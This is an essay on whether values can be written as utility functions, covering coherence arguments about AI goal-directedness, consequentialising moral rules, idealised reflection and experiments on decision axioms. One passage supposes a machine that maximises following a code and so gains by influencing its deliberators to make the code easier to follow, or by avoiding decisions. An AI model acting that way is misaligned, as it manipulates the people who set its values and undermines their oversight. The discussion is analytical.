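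The rule "never break a promise" can be written as a utility function. Because the rule usually permits many different acts, the function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent breaks no promise and 0 to all others. Suppose a woman has promised to visit her father on Sunday, and a recruiter offers her a better job if she flies out that morning. Every history in which she flies scores 0, so she visits her father. She also won't break this promise to keep five others, because a single breach reduces the score to 0.

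If she got a point for each promise she kept, she would break one to keep five. The 1-or-0 version avoids this, but once she has broken a promise, all her possible histories score 0, and she has no reason to keep the next one. Both problems disappear if she gets 1 for keeping the first promise that falls due, 1/3 for the next, 1/9 for the one after that, and so on. Breaking a promise then always loses her more than she could gain from all the later ones, which together are worth only half as much. She also still has a reason to keep the rest after breaking one.

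Risk is harder to translate, because the rule doesn't specify how careful she must be. Under the 1-or-0 function, she would pay any price for a taxi that was slightly less likely to make her late, since only her chance of a perfect record counts. She might also stop making promises. She becomes more reasonable if the function includes her other values and a large penalty for a breach, but then the rule is no longer absolute. If everything else is worth at most 10 to her and the penalty is 1,000, she will never deliberately break a promise, but she may accept a nearly 1% chance of breaking one.

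An infinite penalty doesn't solve this. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, describes a translation of an absolute ban on lying in which each agent gives infinite disvalue to her own lies. If the woman treated breaking promises this way, any option with some chance of a breach would be infinitely bad. The train and the taxi both carry some chance, so she couldn't rank them. Any workable translation has to specify how to handle risk, which the rule left open.

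### Shah's argument

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the construction to criticise a common argument about advanced AI. According to that argument, an intelligent system will not leave itself open to exploitation, so it will maximise the expected value of some utility function. On this view, the system will therefore pursue a goal relentlessly, gathering resources and resisting interference.

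*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs Shah's reply from two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. For example, a robot that only twitches at random maximises a function that assigns 1 to exactly the twitches it makes. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, since the agent could value that history above every other.

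By the same reasoning, the traveller who keeps buying back her own ticket need not be irrational. If her preferences are about whole histories, she may pay $10 each time because she enjoys exchanging tickets. Habryka allowed for this when he made an exception for people who really like riding in taxis.

It also affects what one can claim about reflection. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* hypothesises that a person's values would converge to some utility function given enough time and resources to reflect. It separates this from hypotheses about how AI systems will behave and about how best to model people today. But if any function on histories qualifies as a utility function, the hypothesis's only substantial claim is that the person would settle. Someone whose conduct settled into following a constitution would satisfy it, and so would someone who settled into twitching.

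### Restricting what the function can score

Defenders of coherence arguments reply that they never had such functions in mind. Their examples involve outcomes and limited resources. If an agent wants only as many apples as possible but keeps giving up apples to go round a cycle of trades, no redescription makes its behaviour coherent. Training could also discourage such cycles, because engineers who reward a system for its results will tend to weed out one that runs in circles. According to the *Comment*, Shah's argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah, though her title refers to a pressure towards goals rather than a guarantee of them.

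Shah agrees that people will probably build goal-directed systems. He thinks the reasons for expecting this are facts about training and about what people want from machines, which the theorems don't supply. This seems right. The coherence arguments do make predictions once somebody restricts what the utility function can score, but each restriction needs its own defence, because each excludes something:

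| What the function may score | What this rules out |
|---|---|
| Only the final state of the world | Caring how that state came about, such as whether she kept her promise |
| Only resources, such as money and time | Caring how one uses them, such as enjoying the taxi ride |
| Anything, provided the function is simple | Most human values |
| Anything, provided a human could understand the function | Values very unlike ours |

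A participant in the discussion of *What are we assuming about utility functions?* rejects three of these restrictions. Human values are complex, so a limit on complexity would exclude them. People also care about entire histories, since they would prevent past suffering if they could. And an AI system that extrapolated the values of an octopus might produce a result too alien for us to understand.

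A more promising restriction is to treat two histories as the same outcome unless some person or process that influences the world would care about the difference. Nobody cares exactly how a robot twitches, so no utility function could single out the exact sequence of twitches it produced. Promises would still count, because people care about them. But a reflection process couldn't adopt a fixed list of such differences at the start, because people reflect partly to discover which differences they care about.

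It may be simpler to ask the agent what she cares about. If the traveller says she doesn't enjoy exchanging tickets and only wants to reach the right city, her cycle is a mistake by her own standards, even though an outsider could write down a utility function that fits it. People engaged in idealised reflection have plenty of time to answer this question. The money pump argument then still works against preferences that someone can't justify by any difference she cares about, but not against someone who says she cares about keeping her word.

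### A useful maximiser with constraints

Shah's robot does nothing useful, so a reader could still suspect that any useful system must care only about results. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* tries to answer this suspicion. A writer called deep posted the essay on the forum LessWrong after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their 2025 book on AI risk, which the essay mentions.

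Deep imagines a trading system that pursues only profit and will break the law to get it. A second system gets a utility of 1 for copying the first system's trade if that trade is legal, or for making no trade if it is illegal. The second system maximises expected utility and could still make a lot of money, but it has no incentive to trade illegally. Deep also points out that a chess program can play far better than any human while considering only legal moves.

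Whether anyone will build such systems then depends on how easy they are to train and how well they compete. Deep suggests that twice the usual training might be enough, with one run to produce the profit-seeker and another to train its law-abiding imitator. This approach gives no protection if the profit-seeker is already too dangerous to train.

Deep is unsure how anyone could tell whether a system's constraints would survive its own reflection. People chafe at some constraints, such as having to ask a colleague for permission, but see others, such as being nice to a partner, as part of who they are. A utility function could assign the same penalty to breaking either one. People who reflected might well discard the permission rule and keep the kindness, but nobody could predict this from the penalties.

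### Consequentialising

Moral philosophers have a parallel debate about whether every moral theory is really a theory about producing good consequences. Consequentialism, in its simplest form, holds that an act is right exactly when no available act would have a better outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes consequentialising a rival theory as constructing a ranking of outcomes that, combined with this rule, gives the same verdicts as the rival.

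The project appeals to people who like the rule but dislike what follows from utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total happiness and so might tell a judge to convict an innocent man to prevent a riot. According to Daily Nous' *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, there is something compelling about telling people how to rank the worlds they could bring about and then directing them to the highest. A theory that forbids convicting the innocent could have the same appeal if it ranked worlds differently from utilitarianism.

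Jamie Dreier gave the standard recipe in 1993, which is to count whatever features of an act are relevant under a theory as part of the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, avoiding a broken promise takes priority over everything else. Dreier's *In Defense of Consequentializing* argues that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist equivalent that agrees with it about every act. Douglas Portmore makes much the same claim for any remotely plausible theory.

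Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, shows that the recipe has limits. He treats an act as a choice of one possible world from a finite set. A moral theory specifies which choices are right for each agent and each set. Brown counts the theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds that always puts the right choices, and only those, at the top. He proves that this holds exactly when the theory meets three conditions:

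- Agent neutrality: the same choices are right whoever is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: at least one choice is always right.
- Dominance: if *x* is right and *y* is wrong when both are available, then *y* is never right when *x* is available.

A ban on breaking one's own promises violates agent neutrality. Suppose the woman and her brother have each made a promise, but only one promise can be kept. The ban requires each of them to choose the world in which they keep their own promise, so no single ranking of worlds fits them both.

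An absolute ban can also create dilemmas. If she has carelessly promised the same Sunday to her father and to a friend, whatever she does is wrong. But any ranking of a finite set puts something at the top, so a consequentialist theory must permit at least one of the visits. The 1-or-0 function permits either, because it gives both 0. She might spend Sunday the same way under both theories, but only the absolute ban implies that she did something wrong.

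Brown's clearest example of a theory that violates dominance is one that accepts good enough results. It permits any act that produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best available one. If the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, the third is wrong because it falls below 96, which is 80% of 120. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the option worth 80 becomes right, although the option worth 100 was available both times.

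The student who can't rank law against music also violates dominance. If she is offered law, music and the slightly worse-paid law job, she may choose either of the first two but not the worse-paid job. If she is offered only music and the worse-paid job, she may choose either. The worse-paid job changes from wrong to right even though music is available both times. An incomplete ranking would allow these choices, and Brown considers permitting one. But then some theories fit several rankings, because their verdicts are the same whether two worlds are equally good or incomparable.

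Brown's theorem is compatible with the all-purpose construction because the two treat outcomes differently. Brown lets the same world be available to different people and in different sets of options. In the construction, a history can include who chose and what else was on offer, so taking the worse-paid job when the better-paid one was on offer is a different outcome from taking it when the only alternative was music. The two outcomes can have different scores. The construction can therefore represent every violation of agent neutrality and dominance, but it can't make every option in a dilemma wrong.

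Brown discusses similar moves, in which goodness depends on who is choosing or on the available options. For example, two runners in a race can both aim at winning, although a different result would count as winning for each. He objects that many rankings then fit the theory equally well. The woman never has to choose between an outcome with herself as the chooser and one with her brother as the chooser, so ranking these two either way changes no verdict. He concludes that there would no longer be a single good that everyone ought to maximise.

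This is a serious objection for someone who wants to know what goodness is, but an engineer can use any function that gives the right verdicts. For her purposes, nearly every output can be rewritten as a utility function if the outcomes include enough detail about the choice. Without that detail, a utility function rules out several views that thoughtful people hold and that people might come to hold after reflection.

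### What a rewriting preserves

Brown's consequentialism is a claim only about which acts are right, not about whether their outcomes make them right. He illustrates the worry about such translations with a red house. If its owner pays someone to paint it blue, and the painter builds a blue copy instead, the original is still red.

Rewriting an output as a utility function may preserve a person's choices in cases already considered, her choices in new cases, or her reasons for choosing. The first is easy to preserve, at least if outcomes are described in enough detail.

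Utility functions that fit the same past choices can disagree about new ones. Suppose a friend has seen the woman keep ten promises and wants to represent her values. He could use a function that penalises only her broken promises, or one that penalises everybody's. Both fit all ten cases. But suppose she could stop her brother from breaking two promises by breaking one of her own. Under the first function she should keep her promise, but under the second she should break it, because one breach is better than two. The friend could also assign 1 to the ten histories he has seen and 0 to everything else, but that function would be useless in any new case because every option would score 0.

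The all-purpose construction covers new cases only because it starts from a complete policy. To find out whether an act scores 1, one must first work out what the policy recommends. The function can also mislead people who extend it without going back to the policy. If the friend records the student's two careers as equally good, he will wrongly expect a small rise in a lawyer's pay to settle her choice.

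Even a utility function that is correct in every possible case leaves out the reasons for the values it assigns. For example, the woman and her brother gave a broken promise the same penalty for different reasons, and the function omitted those reasons.

One commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* suggests that a utility function might be a reasonable compromise even where it distorts people's preferences, since nothing could fully satisfy inconsistent preferences. This is a good defence of replacing the traveller's cycle, but a poor one of replacing the student's gap or the dinner guest's refusal to take the largest piece of cake, because the student and the guest can already act on their values as they are.

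### Where HRH's assumption binds

The construction suggests that both the assumption and the objection to Gao's definition matter less inside the HRH process than they seem to. This is an inference from the definition, which neither Gao nor the commenter who objected to it drew.

Requiring a utility function inconveniences the deliberators, but it doesn't stop them from passing on a different kind of output. Suppose that in round forty they decide their verdict should be a code of norms. They can write the code into the revised process *R*′, which may be any program, and have the utility function *U*′ assign 1 to every history in which whoever acts follows the code, and 0 to the rest. The next round can ignore these numbers and read the code. Every later round can pass on its verdict the same way, even if it also has to return a utility function.

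The assumption matters when something outside the process has to act on *U*′. A machine that maximises the chance of having followed a code differs from a person who simply follows it. The machine might arrange to face as few decisions as possible, just as the woman might stop making promises. If the function refers to whatever the code says at the time, the machine could also gain by influencing the deliberators to make the code easier to follow. If the function refers to the code as it stood in round forty, the machine will ignore every later improvement. The deliberators could add conditions to prevent these problems, but they would have to anticipate each one.

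Shah expects an explicitly written utility function to be fairly simple, and a system maximising it to be usually goal-directed. An engineer who asks for a utility function is therefore likely to want something much shorter than one containing an entire code of rules and its exceptions.

If the output has another form, whatever acts on it needs different abilities:

| Output | What the actor needs |
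|---|---|
| Utility function | Probabilities for the results of each option, and a way to search the options |
| Set of utility functions | Those abilities, a rule for choosing when the functions disagree, and a memory of the options it has turned down |
| Unfinished valuation | Probabilities for its propositions, a way to divide them further, and a judgment of when more thought is worth the delay |
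| Structure of reasons | The ability to recognise the relevant properties in an unfamiliar situation, and rules for risk and for conflicts between reasons |
| Revisable procedure | Access to the procedure or a forecast of its verdict, a sense of which acts are reversible, and a safeguard against influencing the verdict |

A utility function suits a simple machine because it leaves the machine no value judgements to make. A revisable procedure leaves many to the actor using it, so it shouldn't be given to an actor that can't tell reversible acts from permanent ones. This is a reason to choose an output that suits the particular actor, but not a reason for the deliberators to think in the same form themselves.

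Deliberators could keep their reasons, doubts and procedures inside HRH and produce a utility function only for an actor that needs one. Programmers do something similar when they write a program in a language they can read and then compile it for a particular machine. When they find a mistake, they correct the original and compile it again. Deliberators would have to decide how long the actor may use a utility function before asking for a new version, and make sure that the actor still has a reason to ask.

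## Does reflection settle on one result?

Deliberators need a single, final verdict to compile into a utility function for some actor. But their conclusions might depend on which book they read first, or they might keep changing their minds. Gao left open which of these would happen in HRH.

### Four ways reflection could go

Suppose the woman's verdict is a single number between 0 and 1, the weight she gives her family as opposed to her work. Each round of reflection turns the old weight into a new one. A fixed point is a weight that another round leaves unchanged.

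- One fixed point: each round moves her halfway towards 0.6. From 0.2 she goes to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55, and from 1 she goes to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65. Wherever she starts, she gets as close to 0.6 as anyone could ask.
- Several fixed points: she starts at 0.5 and has two books to read, one arguing for 0.8 and one for 0.2. A book persuades her completely if its conclusion is within 0.4 of her present view, and otherwise she dismisses it. Whichever book she reads first wins, because the other is then 0.6 away.
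- A cycle: at 0.7 she decides that she has been sentimental and drops to 0.3. At 0.3 she finds herself cold and goes back to 0.7.
- Endless change: she moves by 1/10 in the first round, 1/11 in the second, 1/12 in the third and so on, upwards until she passes 0.7, then downwards until she passes 0.3, then upwards again. The steps shrink towards nothing, but their sum grows without limit, so she never stops crossing the range.

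In the last case, each step is about a millionth after a million rounds, and an observer would probably conclude, wrongly, that she had finished. She will cross again, and each crossing takes only about one and a half times as many rounds as the one before.

In HRH, her weight could also stay at 0.6 for fifty rounds while the process changed, until some new process moved it.

A reflective equilibrium is a state in which someone's judgments and principles fit together. *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, a January 2013 LessWrong comment, distinguishes two senses of the term. Philosophers usually mean a temporary fit that a new argument may disturb, whereas many LessWrong readers meant the state someone would reach after considering every argument. The commenter saw no guarantee that such a final state exists or is unique, and suggested speaking of "the possibly null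 set of eventual reflective equilibria". A reply added that some judgments, such as which side of the road to drive on, are correct only if other people share them, and these could settle either way.

### What an ideal observer returns

Ideal-observer theories, also called full-information accounts, explain what is good for a person by what she would want if she knew enough. Three influential versions return different things. Richard Brandt (1979) had the person consider the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly, and kept the desires that survived. Peter Railton (1986) asked what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want, which is closer to advice. David Lewis (1989) asked what people would desire to desire after imagining it as fully as possible.

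None of these is a utility function yet. Even a ranking of lives requires the informed counterpart to compare them, and *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that this is unworkable. Suppose one of the woman's possible lives is spent in her home village, content and barely aware of anything else. If her counterpart has already lived in six capital cities, she can't find out what that life is like from the inside. She could forget each life before beginning the next and recover all the memories at the end, but each life would have taught her to value different things, and she would still need a standpoint from which to compare them. Idealisation removes limitations that are part of what enables people to value things as they do.

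Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995, that fully appreciating one life may require a personality that makes it impossible to appreciate another. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* goes further and rejects the idea that someone's preference between two lives determines which is better for her. It argues that how she would feel about each life while living it matters, and that how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant.

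Even if these objections hold, reflection could still return a partial ordering of lives. Equally informed counterparts might share some preferences between lives but disagree about others. One could then treat the disputed pairs as incomparable.

### Why idealise at all

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that desires create value should idealise them. We have good reason to change the battery in a slow watch, because the watch is supposed to track the time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could not be wrong. Likewise, Enoch argued, improving someone's desires makes sense if they track an independent truth about what is good for her, but looks arbitrary if her desires determine what is good for her.

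Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that a desire can be about something the person has misunderstood. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want any, though she would love it. To find out which ice cream flavour she likes best, we would let her taste them all, clean her palate between tastings and vary the order. These precautions give her a more accurate idea of what she is choosing, and we can take them without assuming that one flavour is objectively best.

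This is a good defence of giving people information. It doesn't extend easily to the rest of idealised reflection, such as making someone's values consistent or having five people argue about them. The ice-cream test also varies the order of the flavours because order can affect the result, and nobody can clear away the effects of one way of life before trying another.

The answer to Enoch's question affects what we should conclude if two careful groups reflect and reach different results. At least one group has made a mistake if reflection tracks an independent truth, but there may be no mistake if the outcome of reflection is what makes something valuable.

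### Carlsmith on choosing an idealisation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had long leaned towards the view that something is valuable for a person because she would value it after some idealising procedure. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) explains why he came to doubt that this view could supply an authoritative standard.

He compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose program has a slot containing the instruction to maximise paperclips. An engineer can make Clippy cleverer, then check the slot to confirm that its values haven't changed. People have no such slot, so there is nothing to check the result of idealisation against. It has to produce an explicit goal like Clippy's from a tangle of feelings, habits and principles.

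Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a galaxy-sized brain. This counterpart wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines whose appeal he can't explain to the original, and insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He may have seen something precious or become an alien. The same doubt would arise if a novel with no false statements reliably turned altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may regard it as brainwashing, but she would regard it as an insight afterwards, so it is unclear whether her idealised self should read it.

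Someone has to decide which procedure counts, and Carlsmith considers three ways to do so:

- One could look for a procedure that is best regardless of the person's attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, but facts alone don't determine how to weigh a simple principle against a strong intuition, or which voting rule a group of her copies should use.
- One could use the procedure she already favours. But she may be torn between several, or favour different ones depending on what she had for breakfast. She also could never be wrong about it, although people do reject a procedure when they learn that it would cost them something they cherish.
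- One could use the procedure that her idealised self would favour. This is circular, and far too many procedures pass. Someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips may well approve of the brainwashing. "Self-ratification is too cheap," Carlsmith writes.

HRH is vulnerable to this last problem. A revised process that always chooses itself as its successor is a fixed point, but that doesn't show that the process is good. Students might always vote to keep a persuasive teacher even if he teaches them badly.

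Any limit on the procedure also seems arbitrary. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, one can always ask for a hundred copies, or for another committee to check each step. Carlsmith allows that these procedures might converge, and that some disagreement is tolerable. Few of his idealised selves would be likely to want to eat as many bricks as possible, so he can safely treat brick-eating as a mistake even if they disagree about nearly everything else.

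Carlsmith concludes that a person can't always look to a hypothetical self for the answer. At some points she has to choose, and the choice partly creates her values. She can consult her idealised selves as advisers and overrule them. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. Carlsmith says he hasn't fully worked this out.

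When procedures disagree, a person plausibly needs something else to decide between them. It is less clear what she would be relying on if she rejected a verdict that every procedure she trusted had reached. She might trust her present convictions more than any of the procedures. A commenter on the essay used this point against the argument that everyone should bet on convergence because there is nothing to lose if it fails. Someone who already cares deeply about a cause does have something to lose, because the procedure might lead her to abandon it.

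### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Carlsmith's difficulties are easier to examine in a model small enough to calculate. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents such a model. In it, an agent has commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* similarly distinguishes a person's views from the principles meant to represent them.

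Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the model with seven letters and the implications between them. We can replace the letters with opinions the woman might hold. Two are principles, that she should put her family first and that she should make the most of her talents. They conflict, because they disagree about the job:

| Opinion | Family principle | Talents principle |
|---|---|---|
| Visit her father every week | Implies it | Leaves it open |
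| Turn down the job abroad | Implies it | Implies the opposite |
| Keep working | Implies it | Implies it |
| Spend her savings on training | Implies the opposite | Implies it |
| Study every evening | Leaves it open | Implies it |

Three virtues determine how good her state of mind is. Account measures how well the theory's implications match her commitments. Systematicity rewards few principles with many implications. Faithfulness measures how many of her original commitments she has kept. In the illustration, the total is:

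*Z* = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.1 × faithfulness

Each virtue is scored as 1 − *d*², where *d* measures how far she falls short. For account, each commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply adds 1, and each implication she hasn't accepted adds 0.3. Then *d* is the total divided by seven, the number of opinions.

The agent alternates between two steps. She picks the theory that gives the highest *Z* with her current commitments, then the commitments that give the highest *Z* with that theory. She stops when neither step changes anything.

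Suppose the woman is initially committed to the talents principle, to visiting her father, to turning down the job and to keeping her present work. These commitments are inconsistent, since the talents principle implies that she should take the job. If she adopts the family principle as her theory, it contradicts one commitment and has two implications she hasn't accepted, so account is 1 − (1.6/7)², or about 0.95, and *Z* is 0.982. With the talents principle, *Z* would be only 0.940. She therefore adopts the family principle and adjusts her commitments to match it, which raises *Z* to 0.998. She has given up the talents principle because it fitted badly with her other initial commitments.

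Now suppose she begins with all five opinions in the table and neither principle. The two principles fit these opinions equally well, and a random draw early in the process decides which one she adopts. If she had initially opposed spending her savings on training, there would have been no tie and she would have settled on the family principle.

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always ends. There are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments, *Z* never falls, and the agent keeps what she has whenever there is a tie, so she can't return to a combination she has left. The proof relies on a fixed list of opinions, fixed implications and fixed weights. An agent who could revise the weights, as the deliberators in HRH could, would change *Z* itself, and the proof would no longer apply. She might favour simple theories until she saw what they implied, then favour fidelity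 to her first opinions until she saw how messy they were, and keep switching between the two.

The process doesn't always find the best state either. In 500 runs with random starting commitments, 95% ended at the highest possible *Z*. Of these, 75% were full equilibria, in which the theory implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing else.

The agent ends up with a theory paired with a set of commitments. *Z* is a number, but it ranks states of opinion rather than outcomes, and it doesn't determine how much risk the woman should take.

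### Simulated agents

In 2023 the philosopher Andreas Freivogel used the model to test whether different agents would converge. He generated 13,000 random sets of implications among seven sentences and gave each set two random starting points, making 26,000 simulated agents. The weights were 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. He counted only full equilibria, reasoning that an agent who falls short of one still has room to improve.

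About half the agents, 13,621, could reach at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 77% could reach only one, and the rest could reach several, depending on how random draws broke ties. In 2,444 pairs, each agent had exactly one full equilibrium, but the two agents reached the same one in only 27% of these pairs.

Freivogel also asked whether two agents could combine their opinions without contradiction. This was possible for 7% of pairs at the start and 31% at the end. He takes this as evidence that reflection promotes agreement, but some of the rise is automatic. An agent whose own opinions are inconsistent fails this test with every partner, and the process removes such inconsistencies even if the two agents' opinions become no more alike. A separate measure of how many opinions two agents shared rose only slightly.

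For 30 further sets of implications, he tried all 2,186 possible starting points. Typically, about 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, and there were only 22 different equilibria among them. So reflection discards most views. However, for every sentence, some equilibrium included it and another included its negation.

These agents never talk to each other, and seven sentences are very few, so more realistic reflection could produce more or less agreement. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) has since continued the numerical testing. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) used a different model and got a more pessimistic result. Each agent was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and there were many constraints on how the agents deliberated, but it was still surprisingly hard for a community to converge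 on a small number of equilibria.

### Expecting to settle without knowing where

Under certain conditions, an agent has to expect her own valuation to settle. Let *V*ₜ be the student's valuation of a year at the conservatory after round *t*, on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose that in every round it equals the value she expects it to have after the next:

*V*ₜ = Eₜ[*V*ₜ₊₁]

London and Mohseni's refinement principle is a single-step version of the martingale condition, which requires the expected next value in a sequence, given the values so far, to equal the current value. A theorem of Joseph Doob's implies that a bounded sequence meeting this condition at every step converges with probability 1.

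We can see why by imagining a trader who buys a share in her valuation whenever it is at 4 or below and sells it when it reaches 6 or above. Since she never expects the valuation to rise or fall, she must expect his profit to average zero. He earns at least 2 on each completed trade. If he still holds a share at the end, he can lose at most 4 on it, because he paid no more than 4 and the valuation can't fall below 0. So twice the expected number of completed trades can't exceed 4, and she must expect at most two, however many rounds there are. The same argument gives a finite limit for any other pair of levels. A valuation that never settled would have to cross between some pair of levels infinitely often, so she must assign zero probability to its never settling.

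The conclusion depends on several conditions:

- The valuation stays within fixed bounds, and a 7 means the same in every round.
- The equation holds in every round, given everything she has learned by then.
- She has one coherent set of probabilities about the whole future of her reflection, and updates them in the standard way.
- The argument covers acts she can already consider. If reflection keeps suggesting new acts, there may always be some whose value hasn't settled.

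Predictable changes of mind violate the equation. When the woman in the cycle is at 0.7, she can foresee that she will be at 0.3 next. If she noticed the pattern, she might move to 0.5. Settling doesn't require the equation, though, because someone who moves halfway to 0.6 in each round also changes predictably, yet settles on 0.6. The theorem is also only about what the student must expect, and she could be wrong, like Demski's agent who always believes that she will eventually press the button.

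The theorem also doesn't determine where she will settle. Suppose she begins with one consideration in favour of the conservatory and one against, and her valuation is 10 times the share of considerations in favour. In each round she recalls one consideration at random, which reminds her of another on the same side. Her valuation starts at 5 and moves to 6.7 or 3.3 with equal probability, so the equation holds, as it does in every later round. This is Pólya's urn, a standard example in probability. Her valuation is certain to settle, but is equally likely to do so anywhere between 0 and 10. Two copies of her who reflected separately would have only a 19% chance of ending within one point of each other, even though neither made an error that the other could point out.

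### Consequences for the form of the output

A utility function works least well when reflection has several possible results. Gao's preferred system would estimate the function that reflection eventually reaches, but if the result depends on the route, somebody has to specify one route or combine many. Averaging over routes doesn't help the student, because by the equation the average of the values she might settle on is 5, which is where she started. If her reflection never settled, the system's designers would have to pick a stopping point or average over the rounds.

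A set of utility functions can include every result, which works well if the results are similar. If the results are as scattered as the student's, the set can't rank the conservatory against any act worth between 0 and 10. Freivogel's agents show how bad this could get, since no sentence survived in every equilibrium. Leaving out starting points that no real person holds would probably help, but somebody has to decide which ones to leave out.

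The student can act on her present value of 5 and revise it next month, even if her valuations never approach a limit. But without a limit, she loses a reason to wait for a better answer. If further thought would only push her value up or down by accident, she learns nothing by thinking longer, though a new distinction that gave her a better option would still be worth finding.

With a structure of reasons, people can see how deep their agreement goes. Both of the woman's possible equilibria include the opinion that she should keep working, but one bases it on her duty to her family and the other on her duty to her talents. If her family came to need her at home all day, the two would support different conclusions about whether she should keep working. Deliberators could return the reasons that both equilibria recognise without fully settling how to weigh those reasons against each other.

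A revisable procedure can handle endless change more easily than several fixed points, because it doesn't require reflection to end. With several fixed points, two groups could each adopt a process that is acceptable by its own standards but unacceptable by the other's. Neither group could use its process to settle the dispute without assuming that process's authority. The groups could agree on a third process to decide between them, or divide the matters on which they differ, but they would have to use their existing standards to reach that agreement.

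## What people endorse when they reflect on the axioms

The agents in these models are imaginary, but since the 1960s experimenters have studied this kind of reflection in real people, on a much smaller scale. They show a participant that her choices break an axiom, then let her change her choices, reject the axiom, or keep both despite the conflict. If people usually side with the axioms, that is some evidence that longer reflection would lead them to a utility function, but if they usually side with their choices, it might lead them to something else.

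### Allais's problem

Many of these experiments use a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. One version is a lottery with a hundred tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
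| Second choice, risky | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people play safe in the first choice and take the risk in the second. But the two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever gamble they take. Independence therefore requires them to play safe both times or take the risk both times.

Allais considered the common answer reasonable, and someone might defend it by appealing to regret. If she turned down a certain million and then drew ticket 1, she would blame herself. She would blame herself less in the second choice, because she would probably have won nothing anyway.

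Allais put a problem of this kind to the statistician Leonard Savage, who gave the common answer even though his own theory of rational choice ruled it out. Savage later reversed his preference and wrote that he had corrected an error. But he is a poor test case, because keeping his original choice would have meant giving up his theory.

In *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, MacCrimmon (1968) studied business executives. They made some choices, read arguments for and against five postulates of decision theory, discussed them with him for about half an hour, and could then revise their choices. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), which reviews the early experiments, reports that most of the executives' choices satisfied the postulates either from the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that MacCrimmon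 had unintentionally steered the executives into doing what they thought he wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of discussion. In their first experiment, 29 people answered Allais's problem with imaginary money and then read an argument for the answer they had not given. Few changed their minds, and the most common pattern of answers still violated independence.

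In the second experiment, participants read an argument for each side before choosing, both in Allais's problem and in one by Daniel Ellsberg, where people tend to prefer bets with known chances to bets with unknown ones. Participants found the argument against independence more convincing in both problems, yet most of them followed independence in Allais's problem.

A later experiment repeated the first design with 147 people in Germany, who knew that one of their choices, picked at random, would determine their pay. Each read the case against her own answers:

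| Original answers | Argument she read | People | Switched sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed independence | Allais's | 87 | 33 (38%) |
| Broke independence | Savage's | 60 | 32 (53%) |

The switches nearly cancelled out, so about 41% of the subjects broke independence both before and after reading. Before reading, the violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse, which nobody has a good argument for. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's pattern. Reflection had apparently replaced some careless violations with deliberate ones.

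It is hard to know how much of this was persuasion, since 44% of subjects switched after reading only one side. If they were simply obeying, both arguments should have worked equally well, but Savage's worked better. The people who read his argument had already broken the axiom, however, and some may have chosen carelessly, which would have made them more likely to switch.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain all the resistance to independence. Benjamin and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Vincent Eli, who taught people three rules: independence, one based on Allais's reasoning, and one that conflicts with both. Among those who understood all three, the largest group chose as Allais would.

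### Accepting a rule and then breaking it

Only a handful of experiments since 2010 have tested whether people break the axioms by mistake or on purpose, according to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026). Some confront people with their own choices, as Slovic and Tversky did. Others first ask people what they think of the axioms in the abstract.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, presented the axioms abstractly to 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Each axiom was a rule about coloured circles, which stood for unknown gambles with prizes of up to $30. Under the transitivity rule, for instance, if a subject picks red over blue and blue over green, red is selected over green for her. She could apply the rule to that last choice or choose for herself, and the result could determine her pay.

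Four of the six rules were transitivity, independence, a rule closely related to independence, and stochastic dominance. The fifth required a person to make the same choice again when she faced the same pair of options. The sixth, independence of irrelevant alternatives, required her to keep her choice if someone removed an option she had not chosen.

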